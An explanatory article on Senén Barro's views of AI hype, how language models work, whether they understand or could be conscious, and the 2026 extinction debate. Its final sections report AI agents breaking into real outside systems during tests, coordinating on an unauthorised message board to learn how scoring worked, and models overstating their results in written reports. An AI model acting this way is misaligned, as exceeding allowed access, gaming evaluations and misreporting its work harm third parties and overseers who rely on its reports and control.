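# Senén Barro on AI hype and what large language models like ChatGPT really are

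## Who Senén Barro is, how he defines AI and how ChatGPT works

Senén Barro Ameneiro, who usually signs as Senén Barro, is a Spanish computer scientist who often comments on artificial intelligence in the press. He has a doctorate in physics and holds a chair in computer science and AI at the University of Santiago de Compostela, where he was rector from 2002 to 2010. He is now scientific director of CiTIUS, the university's research centre for intelligent technologies. According to the CiTIUS profile *Senén Barro Ameneiro*, he also won Spain's national computing award for 2020, has more than 300 scientific publications and is a founding partner of two companies, Situm Technologies and InVerbis. He has written over 500 popular science and opinion pieces, according to *lecture IA* (2026) from the University of Porto's computer science department (DCC).

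Many of his recent texts and talks concern systems like ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then tuned to answer requests. People disagree about whether such a system understands anything, and about how much of the talk around it is hype, meaning claims about its benefits or dangers that go beyond the evidence. Both debates soon go wrong when people don't know roughly what the system does and what "AI" covers.

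Barro comments on language models as the head of CiTIUS, a centre that trains them. CiTIUS and the Instituto da Lingua Galega, the university's institute for the Galician language, jointly run Proxecto Nós, which builds the language resources and tools that Galician lacks. In a 2023 conference abstract, Pablo Gamallo, a linguist at CiTIUS, explains that language models need a lot of good data and computing power, and that smaller languages are short of both. He says the project therefore collects Galician data and also uses Portuguese, a closely related language. Barro has written that one of the main concerns in the project is keeping its text and speech collections within the law.

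Barro's texts on AI are mostly in Galician and Spanish. USC's publication list *Senen Barro Ameneiro* includes a 2022 interview in the Galician monthly *Tempos Novos* and a 2024 article in the Spanish journal *Vanguardia Dossier* on whether to be afraid of AI. Two longer pieces matter most here for his view of the technology itself. *Intelixencia artificial* (2023) is his introduction, in Galician, to a lecture series of the Royal Galician Academy of Sciences that October. *¿Qué le pide la inteligencia artificial al derecho?* (2025) ("What does AI ask of the law?") grew out of a talk in March 2024 and was published in Spanish in the *Anuario de Filosofía del Derecho*, a yearbook of legal philosophy. In November 2025 he spoke at a symposium on AI and Galician. The abstract of that talk, *A intelixencia artificial tomou a palabra* ("Artificial intelligence has taken the floor"), is in Galician.

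Barro then published a book, *Can Machines Think?*, which he presented in Santiago on 4 March 2026, according to CiTIUS's notice of the launch. He gave a seminar with the same title in Porto on 26 March, and Código Cero's *Senén Barro falará hoxe en Pontedeume de IA* (2026) announced a talk in Galician for 15 October. The notices for the book and the talks list questions (is AI truly intelligent? will machines reach superintelligence?) without his answers, so they are evidence only of what interests him.

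### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common words usually get their own token, and rarer ones break into pieces, so the model can handle a word that never appeared in its training text.

The core operation is easiest to see in a much older method. In *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, Gómez-Rodríguez (2025) looks up the Spanish word pair "unidos de", which occurs thirteen times in a collection of a million words. "Norteamérica" follows it seven times, "América" five times and "trabajar" once, which gives probabilities of about 0.54, 0.38 and 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one of the three words at random with those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the process with the new last pair. Text produced this way, using only counts and random draws, already looks somewhat like language.

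Counting fails for longer contexts because most sequences of even ten words have never occurred before. A language model therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network uses all the preceding text that fits in its window to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, even if nobody has written that text before.

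Training sets the parameters. The network receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The training program then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. That is why, as Gómez-Rodríguez stresses, one system can translate, summarise and answer questions, when each task used to need its own program and specially prepared data. Training is also expensive. In 2023, Barro added investment, above all by very large companies, as a fourth pillar to the usual explanation of the AI boom (better algorithms, more computing power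 and more data). He thought that without it the field would be almost where it was a decade earlier.

After this training, a network can continue text but won't necessarily be helpful. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, as a web page might. Developers of systems like ChatGPT therefore add a second stage, in which people write example answers for the network to imitate and then rank several of its outputs. A separate network learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers are predicted to rank higher. ChatGPT's polite, orderly tone comes largely from this stage. But the rankings reflect what people liked, and a rater who doesn't know the subject can easily prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

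Suppose the network has to continue the Spanish sentence *Rosalía de Castro nació en…* ("Rosalía de Castro was born in…"). The Galician poet was born in Santiago de Compostela in 1837. She later lived and died in the nearby town of Padrón, where her house is now a museum, so many texts put her name next to "Padrón". The network might calculate the following probabilities for the next token. The numbers are invented, and a real model would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens.

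| Next token | Invented probability | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Padrón | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Vigo | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The program draws from the middle column, and in three runs out of ten it gets "Padrón". That word becomes part of the text, which the network uses to calculate the next token. Suppose "en" comes next with probability 0.7 and "1837" after that with probability 0.9. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.189, so nearly one run in five produces *Rosalía de Castro nació en Padrón en 1837*. The sentence is grammatical and gives the right year but the wrong town. If asked for more, the system may describe the house in Padrón where she was supposedly born, because such a description fits the text so far and the procedure never consults a register of births.

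Developers can make the draw less random by lowering a setting called temperature, which shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens before the draw. At a temperature of one half, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the right-hand column. "Padrón" drops from 30% to about 20%. At the lowest setting, the program always picks the most likely token, so the error disappears from this example. But if the training text had led the network to assign 0.50 to Padrón and 0.40 to Santiago, the lowest setting would give the wrong town every time. Lowering the temperature only helps with false answers that come from the draw, not with those that come from the probabilities themselves.

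Such answers are usually called hallucinations. Gómez-Rodríguez adds that the systems are opaque, since there is no reliable way to tell why a model gave one answer and not another. He advises against trusting an answer without outside verification, and leaves open whether the problem will fade as the technology matures or is inherent to it.

### What changed after 2022

The description so far fits the ChatGPT of late 2022 fairly well, and better than it fits the systems of 2026. The reasons are relevant to almost everything people say about "mere" prediction.

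One change is that since 2024 developers have put much more effort into training language models on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model produces many attempts at a problem, often with long intermediate working, and a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code to see if it passes its tests. Training then makes the token sequences that led to correct results more probable. The model still produces its output one token at a time, but the probabilities now also reflect what led to correct results, in addition to what some writer on the internet would have put next or what a rater would have liked. It is harder to say how far this helps with questions that have no answer key.

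The model can now also act through software. It writes a command, such as a web search, another program carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads. In the Rosalía example, a retrieved biography containing the words "nació en Santiago de Compostela" would push the probability of "Santiago" close to one, without any change to the network. A system that repeats this loop over many steps to complete a task is an agent. It can, for example, run a program, read the error message and try again.

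*Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable* (Alonso Betanzos, Peña and colleagues, 2026), a Spanish collection to which Barro also contributed, summarises a chapter by computer scientist Vicent Botti, who argues that "agentic AI" reworks long-established ideas from research on autonomous agents and is not a conceptual break. Botti may well be right about the concepts, but for a user there is still a large practical difference between a program that describes a repair and one that carries it out.

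### Barro's definition of AI

Barro doesn't think a final definition of AI exists, and in the law article he offers his own mainly to point out what he finds most relevant. He says a system has "a certain degree" of artificial intelligence when it shows significant autonomy and rich behaviour in complex and changing domains, can learn from its experience "and/or" is highly competent at solving problems in specialised fields of human knowledge.

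Under this definition, AI comes in degrees, so the useful question about a product is how intelligent it is and in what respect. Because of the "and/or", a system can apparently qualify on one strength alone. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists and did not learn, would qualify through their specialised competence. Barro presumably intended this, since he compares intelligent technologies, which include language models, to a Swiss army knife with a different tool for each job.

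He compares this with official definitions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its own in November 2023. In his paraphrase, an AI system is a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments; systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. Barro finds this "not especially apt". By his account, the definition in the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI according to the risk of each use, covers systems that operate with elements of autonomy and use machine learning or logic and knowledge to infer how to reach given objectives. He considers it no better than the others.

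The wording he gives for the Act is close to a draft that the EU's member states agreed in December 2022. The law adopted in 2024 dropped the list of techniques and follows the OECD text almost word for word. He had already rejected the OECD version, so his objection also applies to the Act, but he is really disagreeing with a single official definition rather than two.

Barro doesn't spell out what is wrong with the Act's definition. A likely complaint is that it covers only what kind of thing a system is, while his criteria concern how well and how independently it performs. Under the Act's definition, a modest film recommender can count as AI just as fully as the most capable agent, because it infers outputs from inputs and influences what people watch. Barro's definition works better for assessing systems, but the Act's works better for deciding which ones the law covers. A manufacturer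 has to know whether the Act applies to its product, and lawyers could dispute the meaning of "a certain degree" of intelligence for years. Barro partly concedes this when he notes that the Act's definition, whatever its faults, will determine where the law applies.

Barro doesn't score any product against his criteria in the article, so the following assessment of the systems described above is not his, and he might dispute it.

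The ChatGPT of 2022 had little autonomy. It only replied to messages, and could not look anything up or act on the world. Its behaviour was rich, but only in text. It could discuss law or medicine fluently and then invent a reference, so it is hard to credit it with a high degree of specialised competence in either. Barro was somewhat more generous about language models in general, writing in the 2025 article that they already handle language as well as people do, or better, in some tasks. He was judging their use of language, however, and competence in law or medicine requires more than that.

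An agent of 2026 is much more autonomous, because it can work through many steps, react to what it finds and change course. In programming and mathematics, which offer the most checkable answers to train on, it is often as competent as a specialist and sometimes more so. The definition doesn't cover the separate dispute over whether such competence amounts to understanding.

Learning from experience is the hardest criterion to apply to both systems. A language model learns during training, but its parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. ChatGPT in 2022 could use what a person had told it earlier in a conversation, but only until the conversation ended. An agent can save notes to a file and read them the next day, which is a limited form of learning, closer to keeping records than to acquiring a skill. If the developer's training counts as the system's own experience, both systems easily meet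 the criterion, but Barro probably means something stricter. In the law article he asks who is liable when a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road gets worse at driving. Much of his own research also concerns learning that continues after deployment, including federated learning, in which phones or medical sensors train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters. By that standard, the typical agent of 2026 is highly autonomous and highly competent but still learns rather little from what happens to it. The OECD definition would class both systems as AI.

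## Whether language models understand, reason or could become conscious

People who ask whether ChatGPT understands may want to know whether it uses information correctly in new cases, which tests can largely settle, or whether it has a mind that grasps what the words mean. A car's navigation system uses information correctly when it finds a way round a closed bridge, but nobody thinks it knows what a river is. The two meanings are harder to keep apart with language models because people normally judge each other's minds by what they say.

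### Barro's claims from 2023 to 2026

In his lecture introduction of October 2023, Barro noted that most AI systems were no longer knowledge-based, meaning they no longer worked from rules supplied by specialists. This makes it harder to discuss whether they understand. An engineer can ask the specialist what a rule in an expert system means, but has no one to ask about a language model's parameters, because nobody wrote them one by one.

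In his 2025 law article, Barro admits that not even AI researchers foresaw the boom in language models. He calls the boom only the start of a new generation of machines, which already equal or exceed people in some language tasks. He writes that machines give us more and better answers all the time, but that people still ask the questions, "or at least" the most relevant ones.

In the same article, he says he thinks there is a real possibility that AI systems will one day acquire "some kind of consciousness". He wants lawyers to start thinking about it, if only in a very abstract way, but he doesn't want to regulate it yet, because nobody regulates science fiction.

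Barro rates AI's language abilities more highly in the abstract of his November 2025 talk on AI and Galician. He writes that AI now makes it possible to handle natural language with enormous quality, fluency and coherence, and with "certain doses of creativity". In both texts he uses the verb "handle" (*manejar* in Spanish, *manexar* in Galician), which suits a claim about competent use and leaves open whether the machine grasps any meaning.

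In March 2026 Barro opened the abstract of his Porto seminar, published by DCC, with the idea from the law article that machines give increasingly better answers but the questions, "especially the most fundamental ones", remain ours. Código Cero said his October talk in Pontedeume, *Poden pensar as máquinas?* ("Can machines think?"), would analyze AI's real capabilities.

These texts don't show that he changed his mind. His view on questions and answers is the same in 2026 as in the law article. The remark about creativity is new, but it comes from a two-sentence abstract for a language symposium, where one would expect him to focus on language.

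Barro's claim about questions depends on what he means by "relevant", since a language model can produce a thousand questions in a few minutes. If a question is relevant only when it matters to people, the claim is close to true by definition, so no advance in AI could overturn it. If he means that machines can't yet pick out the problems most worth solving, the claim is testable and may stop being true. The word "still" in the law article suggests that he means something testable.

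### Can a system learn meaning from text?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. However much text the system is trained on, they argue, its data contain only form and not the things outside language that form relates to.

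They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't work out a useful reply, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

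Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers. A current model gives sensible advice, so this is no longer a good example of what such systems can't do. That doesn't refute the argument about meaning, though, because an octopus could learn such advice from what people have written about bears without ever encountering one.

The argument has a limit, though. Its authors accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with data about what the text refers to. One of their examples is a system that reads huge amounts of code in the programming language Java but never sees what any program does. They say it would be unfair to expect it to run a program. But the newer training on checkable problems depends on what a model's code does when it runs, and many models also train on images. The 2020 argument therefore fits the ChatGPT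 of 2022 much better than an agent of 2026.

In Spain, the sceptical view often appears without the argument for it. Mendivil (2023), in the magazine *Letras Libres*, explained Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots" as a name for two essential features of language models: they don't understand what they say, and they work essentially by calculating how likely one word is to follow another. The claim that they don't understand is a conclusion about this procedure, and it only follows if something like the octopus argument is right.

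In the slides *¿Es realmente inteligente la IA?*, Lopez de Mantaras (2024) put it more bluntly, saying that ChatGPT can generate plausible text "without understanding absolutely anything" of it. He stressed common sense, such as people's immediate knowledge that when a needle makes a hole in an apple, the hole is in the apple, and that one moves an object on a string by pulling the string, not pushing it. He also proposed changing the usual assumptions of a task to test whether a model reasons or merely recites and paraphrases its training text.

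Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu, Alexis Ross and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In one, models had to add numbers in base 9, where each place counts nines instead of tens, so that 27 + 62 makes 100 and not 89. This should defeat a system that has mostly absorbed familiar sums, but not one that has learned what addition is. GPT-4 and other models did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones, but usually better than chance. This counts against both the view that they only recited and the view that they had fully general skills. If understanding means competent use, it was too strong to deny that even the models of 2023 understood "absolutely anything".

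The opposing argument starts from how hard prediction can be. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked people to imagine predicting the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel. To do this well, a system has to keep track of the characters, their motives and the clues, because word frequencies aren't enough. On this view, training favors any internal mechanism that improves the predictions, and for much text the best mechanism is some model of what the text is about.

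Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins, David Bau and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small scale in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to propose moves that were almost always legal. The researchers could then read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model's proposed moves changed to suit the altered board. So they had found a representation of the board that the network itself used to choose moves.

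Such models can also be badly wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen, Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan. The network found valid routes nearly every time, but it coped poorly with detours, and the street map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist.

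Gómez-Rodríguez, writing in Spanish in 2025, asks whether language models understand language, "to a greater or lesser degree", or only simulate coherent answers, and says no definitive answer has won consensus. Allowing for degrees is useful for describing competence, since a system can be good at one thing and poor at another, but less useful for discussing minds, since people first want to know whether the system has one at all.

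He also says that language models bring us closer to passing the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's. Turing proposed the test because he thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to discuss. Barro discusses that question in his book and talks. Passing the test would show great competence in conversation, but someone could accept that and still doubt that machines have minds.

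### Evidence from inside and outside the models

Understanding AI's *Grandes modelos de lenguaje (LLM)*, a Spanish-language explainer, points out that nobody fully understands how large language models work inside, and that finding out may take years or even decades. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute network that closely imitates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. For example, some parts become active for Texas and others for the idea of a capital. They then followed how these parts affected each other and the answer.

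The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated parts of the model associated with Texas, and these, together with the parts for "capital", led to "Austin". To test whether the model had just memorised the answer, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote rhyming couplets, they found candidate rhyme words already active before the second line began, so it had in effect chosen an ending and written toward it.

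This is good evidence of competent use, because the model combined two facts through an intermediate step. It supports what Barro says about skill with language. It is also a start on the research he asks for in the law article, which would make opaque neural systems explainable, for instance in medical diagnosis, though the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

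The tracing gives a reason to distrust models' descriptions of themselves, though it can't show whether Claude experiences anything. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people and learned to add in some other way. A model that outputs "I am sad" may likewise be repeating how people talk about sadness.

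Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple reached a more sceptical conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested models that write out long intermediate working, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 discs need 255 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

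On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the "reasoning" models or better. On medium ones, the extra working helped. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds of model failed completely, and near that point the reasoning models wrote less working even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which named Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen objected that the longest solutions hit the limit on how much a model may write, and that some models had written that they were cutting the list of moves short. When he asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, the models could write one. Some larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution, but Apple's test counted every answer to them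 as a failure.

The objection about the river puzzle is correct for the versions with no solution. But models also failed small versions that do have one, and a list of 255 moves should fit well within the limit. This suggests that the models of early 2025 often knew a method but couldn't carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps. That is a defect for users who want the models to perform competently. It doesn't contradict Barro, who was talking about language and qualified his claim with "in some tasks". Most people would also lose their place long before move 1,023, so the failure has no bearing on consciousness.

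On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a far longer argument, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a particular function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed a much shorter, 76,000-line version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

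No earlier text contained a proof, so Claude can't have recited one. At least in mathematics, this is about the strongest possible evidence of competent use, and the proof goes well beyond the skill with language that Barro credited to machines in the law article. It also fits his remark that machines give better and better answers to questions that people ask, since people had been asking this one for 167 years. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

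It also doesn't show that Claude understood the proof the way a mathematician does. The Lean checker went through every line too, and few people think it has a mind. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether its finder experienced anything.

Models did much worse in a test of AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a method for training AI and compared the results with a recent human method, which two of the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

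This too is a test of competent use. It limits Barro's remark about ever better answers more than it supports his remark about questions, because Epoch AI had already chosen the problem and the models failed to find an answer as good as the human one. One task is also weak evidence about research in general.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also overstated their results in their written reports. A model can write with the fluency and coherence that Barro praises even when its work is weaker than it claims, and a reader who saw only these reports would have been misled. Training that favours confident reports could produce such overstatement without the model having any inner life, though it may look like vanity.

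### Whether AI could become conscious

Barro places AI consciousness in the future, but the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that AI is already conscious, as Fabbretti (2026) reported in October in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind today's neural networks, holds that AI has subjective experience comparable to a person's. Fabbretti notes that many scientists disagree.

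In earlier talks, Hinton supported this with a thought experiment. In it, a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm has to point at an object, but someone secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, so the chatbot points to the wrong place. When someone tells it about the prism, the chatbot replies that the object is straight ahead, but that it had the subjective experience of seeing the object to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using the words "subjective experience" as people do, to describe what the world would have to be like for its perception to be correct.

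The example shows that a machine could use the phrase "subjective experience" correctly. But most people who ask about consciousness want to know whether it feels like anything to be the chatbot, and a machine that felt nothing could give the same reply. Hinton answers that the idea of this additional feeling is a confusion. If he is right, consciousness requires little more than competent use of the phrase, but if he is wrong, none of the evidence above helps answer the question.

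There is no agreed way to decide between Hinton's view and Barro's. In *De Marte a la conciencia*, a November piece in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*, Campanario (2026) points out that without a settled definition of consciousness, it is almost impossible to determine whether an AI has or could have it. People would first have to understand how consciousness works in humans. That counts against Hinton's confidence about the present and makes Barro's "one day" hard to assess. Barro doesn't say in the article what kind of consciousness he has in mind or what would count as a sign of it.

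Barro's legal advice is easier to defend for most of the problems he discusses, because they don't depend on consciousness. He points out that a driver can't make a conscious decision in the milliseconds after an obstacle appears, whereas a self-driving car can choose what to do almost at once. He concludes that the car's behaviour in such a case shouldn't depend on each manufacturer's criteria, a rule the law can impose even if the car feels nothing.

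Barro's advice to think now and regulate later is weaker when applied to consciousness itself. It makes sense if people will notice when machine consciousness stops being science fiction, but at present they might not. A Nobel laureate says it is already real, many of his colleagues disagree, and neither side has a test that the other accepts. The abstract thinking Barro asks of lawyers would therefore have to include what to do while the experts still disagree.

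## Hype, human-like descriptions of AI and warnings of extinction

At the end of his law article, Barro asks lawyers to help explain AI to the public because he thinks too many unqualified people are doing it. AI is all over the media and social networks, which he says has produced many supposed gurus. Some specialise in apocalyptic talks that always end with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, wiping out humanity. Others expect AI to solve all our problems, including death.

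Barro doesn't name the people he criticizes, so his complaint is hard to check, even though it is easy to agree with. It isn't clear whether he means to include researchers who give reasons for thinking extinction is possible or only people who present it as certain, though his use of "always" suggests the latter.

In response, he wants real experts to tell people the truth about their own fields, simply but rigorously, and to speak louder as the noise grows. He also wants the public to learn enough about AI to know their rights. Barro does some of this work himself. Código Cero announced that his October talk at Pontedeume's cultural centre would cover how to get the most out of AI tools safely and democratically.

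Barro also calls for binding law. He dismisses many companies' ethics committees as "ethics-washing" and recalls that Google set one up and soon abolished it. He wants the law to regulate uses of AI, not the technology, because lawmakers would have to rewrite a law on the technology itself constantly. He says a word processor needs lighter rules than a chatbot used by people with psychological problems. He thinks uncertainty about the rules is one of the main obstacles to innovation, and rejects the common view that regulation is the worst thing for it. He admits that many of his colleagues disagree about legal limits.

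In the same article, Barro still calls AI the most transformative technology people have ever invented, with the possible exception of language. One of his footnotes also shows how easy it is to exaggerate. He writes that in a 2023 Ipsos survey the number of people expecting AI to affect their lives drastically within three to five years had grown by more than 60%. According to Stanford's *AI Index 2024*, which he cites in the preceding footnote, the share rose from 60% to 66%.

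### Headlines and public expectations

Studies of early press coverage of ChatGPT support part of Barro's complaint. Maya Karanouh's *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media* (2023) used software to analyse 10,902 headlines from November 2022 to March 2023. More headlines were positive than negative. Over 65% of the most frequent words concerned big technology companies and their affairs, while subjects such as jobs, ethics and copyright were rare or absent.

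Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines by theme for *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*. They found a good deal of sensationalism, and one of the themes was "impending danger." So both of the exaggerations Barro describes reached readers. But neither study checked whether the stories under the headlines were accurate, and a frightening or enthusiastic headline is hype only if the evidence doesn't support it.

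Spanish coverage in September 2026 was mixed too. On 10 September, *¿Puede la IA perder el control y amenazar a la humanidad?* (del Castillo, 2026) reported that an expert committee convened by the UN considered loss of control a real possibility with "catastrophic consequences". Five days later, del Castillo published *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta* (2026), an interview with the head of AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, who used to work at Meta. Canton says that AI won't kill us all and that the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. Both articles drew on experts rather than gurus, and the experts disagreed.

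Barro doesn't say in the law article that the public overestimates AI, and there is some evidence against that view. For *The AI expectations gap*, published in October, Anthropic (2026) surveyed its own staff and US adults using the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

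This doesn't settle who is right about 2030. The staff see unreleased models, but they also work for a company whose value depends on such discoveries. Outside experts were quite cautious in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050. Outperforming professionals so widely is much harder than making a single discovery, and the panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. Still, most US adults did not expect AI to cure death any time soon.

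### The briefing of September 2026

The extinction debate reached the Spanish front pages after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Alarma global por el avance sin freno de la IA* (Vázquez, 2026) reported that he had accused the big AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Leading developers then called for a slowdown because they feared losing control, according to Euronews' *Los grandes desarrolladores de IA reclaman pisar el freno* (2026).

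On 18 September the Science Media Centre España, which puts journalists in touch with scientists, held a briefing with three Spanish AI researchers. Its report, SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), quotes Barro as saying there is currently no basis for claiming that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future. He added that AI had become capable and autonomous enough for people to worry about cybersecurity and the lack of a "regulatory framework". The Spanish original, SMC España's *Inteligencia artificial, sus ‘superpoderes’ y el relato apocalíptico* (2026), uses the broader phrase *marco de control* ("framework of control"), which could also include technical limits and outside inspection.

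Barro's claim is about the present. He didn't call the risk impossible, and he gave no probability for later decades.

Barro compared AI companies to carmakers who care only about making engines more powerful and neglect roads, signs, road safety and the education of drivers and pedestrians. He also complained that academic research had lost touch with the cutting edge of AI because it lacked public investment, not ability. He said that this and the companies' secrecy make it hard to know what is happening or how to respond. In his view, the companies leading the field are getting out of hand, rather than AI itself.

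Vázquez quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic making a similar point. According to Marks, people there worry more the more senior they are, but the work continues because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible competitors. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has applied the same reasoning to countries, saying the United States can't pause because China won't. Barro and some of the alarmed insiders largely agree about what is driving the race but disagree about how badly it could end.

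Ramón López de Mántaras, who also denies that ChatGPT understands its own text, was much more suspicious of the warnings, in which he saw marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. He argued that describing models as if they had human abilities makes them look extraordinarily advanced, autonomous and powerful to investors, customers and the public. In the Spanish report he says that this anthropomorphism "becomes advertising", which appears in the English version as "a marketing ploy" and so suggests intent. The Spanish wording is easier to defend, because a human-sounding product can benefit its maker even if nobody intended it as an advertisement.

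*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment by Michelle Cohn, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues, gives this some support. In it, 2,165 people in the United States used a simulated language model. Some only read its answers, while others also heard them, and the system called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard a voice attributed more human qualities to the system and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised the accuracy ratings in only one of the contexts tested. A human-like presentation can therefore make people trust an answer more even when the answer is no better, though the experiment doesn't show what impresses investors.

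Some human-sounding descriptions of AI are accurate, however. An agent that works for hours without instructions is autonomous in the ordinary engineering sense, which is also the sense Barro's own definition of AI relies on. Calling it ambitious or frightened would go beyond the evidence.

López de Mántaras didn't think slowing down was enough. He wanted to redirect AI from general-purpose tools like ChatGPT and Claude towards more specific and controllable systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS Alicante research centre, said current tools are already dangerous. Leaving aside people who deliberately use them for cyberattacks, she thought the hardest problem was that the tools can behave this way unpredictably.

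According to Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, all three speakers argued that talk of extinction works as a smokescreen for more immediate problems. In SMC Spain's report, only López de Mántaras makes remarks like this, and the quotes from Barro are milder.

### When models entered real systems

Oliver had recent examples to draw on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly, it seems, to find out how the test's scoring worked.

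*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal this. Meta and Google also confirmed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

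Barro's remark about the companies only partly fits these cases. Anthropic made the configuration error, and a more careful company might have prevented the break-ins. But the error explains how the models could reach real systems, not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. At OpenAI, nobody had planned for hundreds of agents to coordinate. In both cases, the companies lost control of their AI in a fairly literal sense, although only for a limited time and with limited effects.

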